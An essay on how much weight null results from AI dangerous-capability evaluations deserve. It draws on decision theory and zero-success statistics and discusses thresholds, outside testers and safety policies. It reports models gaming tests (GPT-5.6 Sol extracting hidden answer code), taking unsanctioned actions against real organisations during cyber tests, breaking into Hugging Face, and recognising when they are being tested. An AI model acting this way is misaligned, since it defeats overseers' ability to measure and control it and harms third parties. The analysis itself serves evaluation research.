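# What "No Dangerous Capability Found" Is Worth: Null Results in AI Capability Evaluations

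## What a null result is and who acts on it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Testers are most concerned about biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research that advances faster than anyone can manage. In September 2023, companies that build the largest models began to publish policies committing them to such tests. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research nonprofit that also tests models.

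In many of these tests, the model fails the task or performs below the level at which the developer has promised stronger protection. Such a finding is called a null result. Null results matter because a company may release a model, or leave a safeguard off, partly because its testers found nothing alarming.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model's excellent explanation of uranium enrichment might bring a state with a civilian nuclear programme closer to a bomb, but it brings a person without centrifuges no closer. So "no dangerous capability found" always means that none was found for a specific kind of actor, with specific tools, aiming at a specific harm.

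### From a feared harm to a release

Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. One harm the company fears is a well-funded team designing a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic thinks such teams are limited today mainly because very few specialists could do the work. It therefore set a capability threshold called CB-2, a level of ability at which it has said a model needs stronger safeguards. A model crosses CB-2 if a team with good resources could use it in place of a world-leading specialist and carry a new weapon from design through to dissemination. A lower threshold, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

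Nobody can test for CB-2 directly, because the direct test would be to build the weapon. Testers instead use indicator tests, measurable tasks whose results stand in for the threshold. The fullest account of these tests is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a model). The Opus 5.5 judgement relies heavily on this account of Mythos 5.1, a slightly older model. Experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insight that few experts could give. In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Other tests needed no human partner. In one, the model had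 to predict and design RNA sequences, and Anthropic could compare its scores with those of 57 people at the leading edge of the field.

The human-run results were mixed. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it 0. In the crop exercise, the teams with plant-disease specialists did slightly better than the generalists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Taken alone, the crop exercise looks more like a warning than a null result. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses: it had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only a real expert would catch. The company concluded, "with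 some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

No single score settled the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, made this complaint about the next card in the series. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agreed that the newer model stays below CB-2 but asked how high a score would have to be before Anthropic decided otherwise.

Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. The reasoning is sensible, but it makes the newer null result depend on the older one, so if the experts misjudged Mythos 5.1, the mistake carries over to Opus 5.5. Some results have also changed while the verdict has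 stayed the same. In a later exercise of the same general kind, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes from the November card.

Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, despite the rule-out (the conclusion that a model is below a threshold).

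The card's other main null result concerns the speed of AI research. The fear is progress fast enough to threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and the threshold is a model that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large top-tier research teams. Anthropic had updated both this threshold and the one for novel weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The company's own evidence was that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that AI could account for.

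Anthropic added that outside testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) acknowledges the limits of that support in its summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation. Its testers had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. They looked for signs of dramatic acceleration and did not try to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

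In early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz cited that estimate when objecting to Anthropic's decision to report the same null result for Mythos 5.2. The estimate came after the release of Opus 5.5, so it does not show that the September finding was wrong. But if METR's factor and Anthropic's doubling measure roughly the same thing, an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 is a weak basis for saying that the company is below 2.

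### Four findings that look alike

"Did not reach the threshold" can describe four different findings, and a reader who sees only that verdict cannot tell which one the testers made.

The simplest null result is a count of zero. No expert on Anthropic's panels has yet given any model the top rating, which means equal to a world-leading expert. The value of a zero depends on how many chances there were for a different result. A panel of experts offers far fewer chances than a task that a computer can repeat thousands of times.

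A model that scores below a set threshold may still have succeeded at part of the task. One of Anthropic's CB-1 tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus while evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even the "low concern" level required all ten, so the result counts as a miss. How much the miss means depends on where the threshold is set and how accurate the grading is. Anthropic thinks the automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would never yield a working virus, and it intends to drop the test. The model passed the other CB-1 tests, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80. Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities despite the DNA test result.

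Trials with people produce a third kind of null result. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only the usual resources, and find no statistically significant difference between them. Chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap of the size they saw, but a real effect could still exist. The best-known case is a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multistage biological procedure. In another study, which CSIS discusses alongside it, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The trial's null result doesn't contradict this finding, because writing a protocol and carrying one out are separate abilities.

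Finally, the measurement itself may be too unreliable to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and the higher figure is well beyond the range where the tasks give reliable readings. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement may well be right,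 but it rests very little on the time horizon test and mainly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored inside the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. These are good reasons to distrust the score, but they don't suggest that the model is below the threshold, so it is a mistake to read "inconclusive" as "nothing found".

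### Ability, tendency and safeguards

All of this concerns what a model can do, which is a separate question from what it tends to do. A perfectly obedient model may be dangerous if a malicious user directs it, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

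A model's tendencies can still distort a measurement of its ability. A model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. To get around this, developers test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. Anthropic used one for its expert sessions and CB-1 tests on Mythos 5.1, and found that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that, as a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

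Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so they have the same ability, but Fable blocks certain biology and cybersecurity requests that Mythos will answer for vetted users. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now gives to many models at regular intervals. Most models' results held steady through October, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A finding that "the model did not help" may therefore describe a filter on a particular day, in which case it would not hold for anyone who got past the filter or stole the weights.

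### Who has to decide

The first readers of a null result are the people inside a company who decide whether to release the model and with which protections. Under OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpts, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A null result at High therefore lets the company release the model without those particular safeguards, and a null result at Critical lets it continue developing the model.

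These committees also decide whether to treat a model as dangerous when test results are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Similarly, Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, so it assumes that the model does. It is also uncertain about CB-2, but concludes that the model does not cross that threshold. It applies expanded safeguards anyway.

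Outside evaluators such as METR decide whether the evidence lets them support the developer's conclusion. Their independence is limited. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, although METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. METR tells the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

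Government institutes have to choose what to test next and how soon. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. At that pace, a null result from the spring is a poor guide to what models can do by the autumn.

Regulators must decide whether to accept a company's claim that its model is below a threshold that the company usually set itself. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company that follows the code will always have a null result to defend. Lawmakers considering stricter rules face a harder decision, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence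 dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but the harm may come before the data are conclusive.

The public mostly learns of the result from a release announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, and says the model has the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. A customer choosing a coding tool needs little more than that, but a voter deciding whether to support tougher laws would have to read the system card and know which of the four kinds of "nothing" each finding was.

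## When a null result can change a decision

A committee deciding whether to release a model usually has some view of the danger before its testers report, based on how the previous model scored and how much more capable the new one seems. A null result helps only if it leads the committee to a better choice than it would have made from that earlier view alone. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) therefore advise test designers to settle which decisions depend on a test before they build it. They say a test can do harm in two ways. It can miss a dangerous capability, so that people take a serious risk without knowing it. It can also be so strict that it holds back harmless models, and people may then distrust it when a real danger comes.

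The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected loss falls because they learn a test result before deciding. The general theory goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Raiffa's memoir *Decision Analysis* (2002) describes the standard problem as a tree with four moves, which alternate between the decision-maker and chance. The decision-maker picks an experiment, sees the result, acts, and learns the truth. For an AI company, the moves would be choosing a test, getting a null result or an alarm, adding safeguards or leaving them off, and finding out whether the model was dangerous.

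Each chance move needs a probability, and Raiffa and Schlaifer let experts estimate it. Many statisticians objected. Raiffa recalls how Jimmy Savage, a founder of the judgement-based school, answered complaints about such imperfect inputs: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." AI companies also have to rely on judgement, because nobody has a long record of dangerous models to calculate a frequency from. But when Raiffa and Schlaifer collected estimates from engineers and marketing specialists, the ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time.

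Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, developed the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. In his example, a company bidding for a contract must decide how much to pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid. The answer depends on the money at stake as well as the probabilities, and a fact that would not change the bid is worth nothing to the company.

### A null result that changes the choice

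Suppose a company can add safeguards that would fully prevent a new model from causing harm. They cost 5, counting engineering time and lost sales, whether or not the model is dangerous. If the company releases a dangerous model without them, the harm costs 100. The numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters. Leaving the safeguards off has an expected cost of 100 times the probability that the model is dangerous, so adding them has the lower expected cost whenever that probability is above 5%.

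Before testing, the company's prior probability that its model is dangerous is 10%. Its test has a sensitivity of 0.8, meaning it flags 80% of dangerous models, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, meaning it also flags 5% of harmless ones. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous. The test returns a null result for 20 of the dangerous models and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. Of these 875 null results, 20, or 2.3%, come from dangerous models.

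Bayes' rule is the general form of this count. With prior p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

P(dangerous, given a null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The calculation is quicker with odds. A null result divides the odds of danger by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which here is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. The odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:43.

At 2.3% the safeguards no longer pay, so the null result changes the company's choice. To find out what the test was worth, compare the expected loss with and without it. Write C for the cost of the safeguards, L for the harm, and "min" for the smaller of two costs, since the company always picks the cheaper option:

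Value of the test = min(C, pL) − [P(alarm) × min(C, L × P(dangerous, given an alarm)) + P(null) × min(C, L × P(dangerous, given a null))]

Without a test, the company adds the safeguards and loses 5. With the test, it adds them only after an alarm, which happens 12.5% of the time, so their expected loss is 0.125 × 5 = 0.625. After a null result, the company leaves them off. The test misses dangerous models that make up 2% of all models, and each one loses the company 100, which adds 0.02 × 100 = 2. The total expected loss is 2.625, so the test is worth 5 − 2.625 = 2.375.

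That figure is also the most the company should pay for the test. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state as a theorem that you should always put off a decision if doing so lets you observe, free of charge, something that might change it. But AI testing is far from free. A demanding cyber test may need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A test can also cause harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. The company should subtract any such expense or harm from the 2.375.

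### A null result that leaves the choice alone

A weaker test, which can result from weak elicitation, might have a sensitivity of 0.4 and the same false-alarm rate. It would miss 60 of the 100 dangerous models. Those 60 would be among its 915 null results, so a model with a null result would still have a 6.6% probability of being dangerous. At that probability the safeguards are still worth using, as they are after an alarm. The test therefore has zero value to the company, because it would use the safeguards whatever the result.

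The null result still lowers the probability of a dangerous capability from 10% to 6.6%, but the committee might mistake that for permission to drop the safeguards. If the company dropped them after every null result from the weaker test, its expected loss would be 6.425, compared with 5 if it skipped the test and added the safeguards.

With a 10% prior, the null result changes the company's choice only if the test's sensitivity is above 0.55. The company therefore needs good reason to believe that sensitivity is above 0.55, but it doesn't need a precise figure. If the testers think sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.4 are equally likely, a single test is worth 0.475, the same as a test with a sensitivity of 0.6.

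Sensitivity also depends on how dangerous the model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put models and tests on one scale of danger and estimate a model's level as the highest that any test registers. This estimate is a lower bound, since they assume that tests can miss a danger but never register one that isn't there. The chance of missing a model that has crossed a threshold is exp(−R), where R is the total detecting power of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. A model just past the threshold is therefore easier to miss than one far past it, because fewer tests lie in between. If the tests are evenly spread, a set that misses 20% of models at some distance past the threshold will miss about 45% of models half as far past it. A miss rate of 45% means a sensitivity of 0.55, the point at which the null result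 in the example stops being useful. Companies test each model in turn, so the first one to cross a threshold will probably be only a little way past it, where the tests are most likely to miss it.

The size of the harm matters just as much. If an unprotected dangerous model would do 1,000 in harm instead of 100, safeguards are worth using whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. A null result from the good test leaves that probability at 2.3%, so it no longer changes the decision. To bring a 10% prior below 0.5%, a test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. I expect null results from many tests for mass-casualty weapons to leave the decision unchanged too, because the harm is so much larger than the cost of a filter.

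### Doctors with the same problem

Doctors make this calculation when they decide whether to treat a patient for tuberculosis. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review a method from the 1970s and 1980s that gives the range of priors within which a test can affect treatment. In the notation of the AI example, the limits are:

Lower limit = fC / [fC + s(L − C)]

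Upper limit = (1 − f)C / [(1 − f)C + (1 − s)(L − C)]

Safeguards are not justified below the lower limit even after an alarm, and they are still justified above the upper limit after a null result. The range between the limits is 0.33% to 20% for the test with a sensitivity of 0.8, and 0.65% to 7.7% for the weaker test. The weaker test therefore can't change the decision of a company whose starting probability is 10%.

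Decroo, Henríquez-Trujillo and colleagues (2017), in *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, applied the method to a group of HIV-positive patients in Uganda whose sputum showed no tuberculosis bacteria under the microscope. Xpert, a rapid genetic test, detects only about 61% of tuberculosis cases in such patients. Doctors treated 90 of the patients, 22 of whom had tested negative on Xpert. Decroo and colleagues argue that treating a patient despite a negative result can be rational. They used a figure from Rwanda, 12%, as the probability of tuberculosis above which treatment is worthwhile. They estimated that if a doctor had put the probability above 28% before the test, a negative Xpert result could not bring it below 12%.

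The defence works only for patients who looked sicker than average. The average probability of disease in the tested group was about 17%, and by the paper's counts a negative result lowers that to about 7%, well under the treatment threshold. The 22 doctors' decisions were reasonable if their patients had other strong signs of disease, but the published data don't show whether they did.

Doctors can measure the sensitivity of a rapid test by checking its results against a laboratory culture of the bacteria. AI testers have no set of models known to be dangerous to try their tests on, so their estimates of sensitivity are mostly judgement.

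The tuberculosis studies also suggest that people don't act at the threshold their own values imply. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around a 2–3% probability of disease, yet most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors mind causing harm more than failing to prevent it. An AI committee could similarly say that safeguards are worth adding above a 5% probability of dangerous capability, but add them only above 30%. At a 10% prior, it would then leave them off with or without the null result.

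### Running a test and receiving a null

If the prior is lowered to 2%, the company would leave the safeguards off without any test, at an expected loss of 2. With the better test, a null result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.4%, and the company still leaves the safeguards off. An alarm raises the probability to 24.6%, and the company adds them. Alarms occur 6.5% of the time and add 0.065 × 5 = 0.325 to the expected loss, while missed dangerous models add 0.004 × 100 = 0.4. The expected loss with the test is 0.725, so running it is worth 1.275, even though a null result would not change the company's decision.

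The value of a null result is therefore the improvement from switching to a better choice after seeing it. The value of running the test is different because it averages that improvement over every result the test might have returned.

| Prior | Sensitivity | Probability after a null | Probability after an alarm | Choice without the test | Choice after a null | Value of the null received | Value of running the test |
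|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.3% | 64% | Safeguards | No safeguards | 2.71 | 2.375 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 6.6% | 47% | Safeguards | Safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 24.6% | No safeguards | No safeguards | 0 | 1.275 |

In the top row, all of the test's value comes from the null result, which saves 2.71 and occurs 87.5% of the time, for an average of 2.375. In the bottom row, all of the value comes from the alarm.

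A company in the bottom row can fairly say that it was right to run the test, but it can't use the null result to justify the release, because it would have released the model in the same way without one. Its reason for releasing was the 2% prior, so a sceptic should ask where that number came from.

The same null result may still change a different decision. Suppose the company is also considering whether to publish the model's weights, which it could never take back. If publishing a model with the dangerous capability would cost 500 and keeping the weights private costs 5, publishing is the better choice only when the probability that the model has the capability is below 1%. The null result lowers that probability from 2% to 0.4%, so it changes this decision but not the one about safeguards.

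### If nobody would act on an alarm

All of these values depend on the company adding safeguards after an alarm. If it would release the model unprotected whatever the test showed, its expected loss would be 10 at a 10% prior and 2 at a 2% prior, with or without the test. Both the test and a null result would then be worth nothing, however sensitive the test was.

The effect of ignoring some alarms depends on the prior. At a 2% prior, a company that acts on half of its alarms gets half the test's value, about 0.64. At a 10% prior, the company would have added safeguards without testing, and a null result lets it drop them. If it drops them after every null result but adds them after only some alarms, the test does more harm than good unless the company acts on at least 68% of alarms.

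Bova and colleagues name competition between AI companies as one reason people might fail to act on good test results. The cost of the required response is another. Suppose an alarm obliged the company to pause development at a cost of 60, instead of adding safeguards at a cost of 5. Pausing would be worthwhile only if the probability of a dangerous capability were above 60%, and in the 2% case the alarm raises it to only 24.6%. A company weighing these costs would ignore the alarm or try to avoid declaring one.

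Anthropic has made a version of this argument about itself. Until February 2026, its policy implied that it would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company said it dropped this commitment partly because such burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they note that it kept its existing protections. On that reading, the change made little practical difference. But Anthropic's explanation also means that it had a reason to prefer null results in some of its earlier evaluations.

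Other companies still promise a firm response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's promise not to deploy a model that reaches a critical threshold until it has found and added appropriate safeguards. But such promises can change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety policies and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, though the direction was the same when other models repeated part of the work. A written promise to act on an alarm is some evidence that the company would do so, but an outsider should check that the promise is still in the current version.

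### Do results alter releases at all?

In a comment under the post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) expects companies' results to have little effect on their safeguards or their training and release decisions. The comment gives no examples, but the post has evidence on a related point, that companies rarely explain which result would change their minds. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI placed it below the threshold without explaining why. If a company never specifies which results would be alarming, it can interpret almost any score as consistent with the release it had planned.

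However, a low rate of altered releases doesn't prove that a company ignores its tests. In the 2% case, the test raises an alarm for about one model in fifteen, so a company that acted on every alarm could still go through a dozen releases without changing one. From outside, it would look just like a company that ignored its tests. The two differ in what they would do after an alarm, and a record of only null results contains no information about that.

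A company can also have a good reason to leave its safeguards unchanged after a null result. Anthropic kept its expanded biological safeguards on Opus 5.5 in September despite the rule-out, much as the company with the weaker test keeps its safeguards at 6.6%. The objection is right that such a null result did not determine the safeguards, but that does not mean the company was careless.

Defenders of testing can reply that a company must decide when to start building safeguards, which take time, as well as whether to release a model. Suppose the present model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, but its successor has a 10% chance and will be ready before the company could finish any safeguards started later. Starting now carries a loss of 5, and having nothing ready for a dangerous successor carries a loss of 100. If an early-warning test can predict a dangerous successor with a sensitivity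 of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the calculation is the same as in the first example. A null result lowers the probability of a dangerous successor to 2.3%, the company can put off the work, and the test is worth 2.375. The same null result may not affect the decision to release the present model.

Such a test has to give its warning early. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how developers try to arrange this. They choose a safety buffer, such as a number of months, and set the tests so that a model that reaches the mark is still that far from the real threshold. An easier mark will probably bring more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose to 0.3, the test would still be worth 1.25, so early warning can be worthwhile even when it leads to a good deal of unnecessary caution.

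Anthropic's experience gives the reply some support. When it announced the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said the old one had pushed it to develop the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, which it switched on in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and nobody can tell how soon it would have built the filters otherwise. The push it describes also came from the prospect of crossing a threshold, which is not quite the same as learning from a test. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer gave useful null results. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

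A result can change a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in which early tests are less accurate but leave more room to change course. Much outside testing happens late. Some testers told Axios in July that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a null result in the week before release comes too late to guide how the company secures the model while building it.

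## What zero successes can show statistically

A single successful break-in proves that a model can hack at least one system, but a failed attempt proves much less, because the model might succeed on the next try or with a better prompt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, mainly because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance.

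If testers make the same kind of attempt many times and every one fails, they can calculate an upper bound on how often the model would succeed at attempts of that kind. The bound applies only to the conditions they tested, so it isn't an upper bound on the model's ability.

### The bound after a clean sheet

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 10% success rate fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, so ten straight failures don't rule out that rate. They do make a 40% success rate hard to believe, because at that rate they happen only 0.6% of the time.

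By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce such a clean sheet less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that survives, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They use it for n above 30.

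| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate left open (95% confidence) | Rule of three | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Two careful testers can publish different upper bounds from the same data if they choose different tail probabilities. Martin Bland, a statistician at the University of York, uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the upper bound on the success rate after ten straight failures from 26% to 31%.

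*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the standard agent's rate. Even if the two were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

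Winkler and colleagues object to treating 1.8% as an estimate of the risk, because it is the highest rate consistent with the data and doctors usually have other knowledge to draw on. If doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and give a 95% chance to a rate below 0.75%, then their best estimate after 167 clean cases is 0.022%. A worst-case figure can also make a danger look less likely than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had returned about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of that rate. An AI company that assumes the worst about its false-alarm rate would likewise take its alarms too lightly.

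The objection is sound, but it helps AI testers less than radiologists. Radiologists knew from long use how risky the old agent was, whereas the record of an older AI model is a poor guide to a new one that its developer built to be more capable. With few attempts, the upper limit also depends mostly on the choice of prior. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of priors that includes the standard "uninformative" ones, and after ten trials with no successes the upper limit ranged from almost nothing to 24%.

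### Small rates and many attempts

Even at a success rate of 0.1%, a person who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. How easily someone could make 1,000 attempts depends on the harm. A hacker often learns within seconds whether an exploit works and can automate the retries, but someone with 1,000 candidate protocols for growing a virus would have to try them in a laboratory.

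If testers see no successes in n attempts, the highest success rate they cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one at which n more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Zero successes therefore give little reassurance about an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To show with the same confidence that the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is below 1%, testers need about 298 failures, with no successes, for each attempt the attacker will make, or 298,000 for an attacker with 1,000 attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, so testers cannot afford that many attempts at long tasks.

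Testers can learn more from a few attempts by splitting a long task into steps. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with two Gemini 1.0 models. They divided one task into four milestones and started the model ten times from a prepared state before each milestone. Both models failed all forty runs. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse that record at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures at the whole task would have been consistent with success rates up to 8.8%. If the steps are independent, ten failures at each of the four are consistent with at most about a 0.006% chance of passing all four, which is 8.8% to the fourth power.

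How long that protection lasts depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate from the record how many attempts, each at a single step, an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is only ten. Hackers who gain a foothold in a network often keep it, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth for cyberattacks.

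### Testing for absence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. This rewards weak testing for dangerous capabilities, because a small enough test will almost never find a significant effect. For the same reason, the confidence interval from the 153-person biology trial is more informative than "no significant difference". *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) reverses the burden of proof. Its one-sided test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and the model passes only if its results would be improbable at such a rate.

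At a 5% error rate, 299 straight failures are enough to show that a model's success rate is below 1%. Ten attempts are too few, even if all of them fail, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all ten 90% of the time.

A test also needs power, a good chance of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. If the testers make 299 attempts and tolerate no successes, a model with a true success rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. If they make 473 attempts and tolerate one success, the chance of passing a model with a true rate of 1% stays at 5%, but the 0.1% model now passes 92% of the time. One success in 473 attempts supports the claim that the model's success rate is below 1%, but it also proves that the model has the ability, so a company that reports only the low rate leaves out part of what it learned.

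Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited null results came from tests too small for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a similar shortfall for eight public test sets, most of which check whether a model will produce harmful output. Seven of the eight are large enough that a result of zero harmful outputs would rule out a true rate of 1%, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output 12% of the time on the largest set, which has 2,100 items, and 59% of the time on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 prompts. Kaur assumed these rates, so the calculation doesn't show how dangerous any model is.

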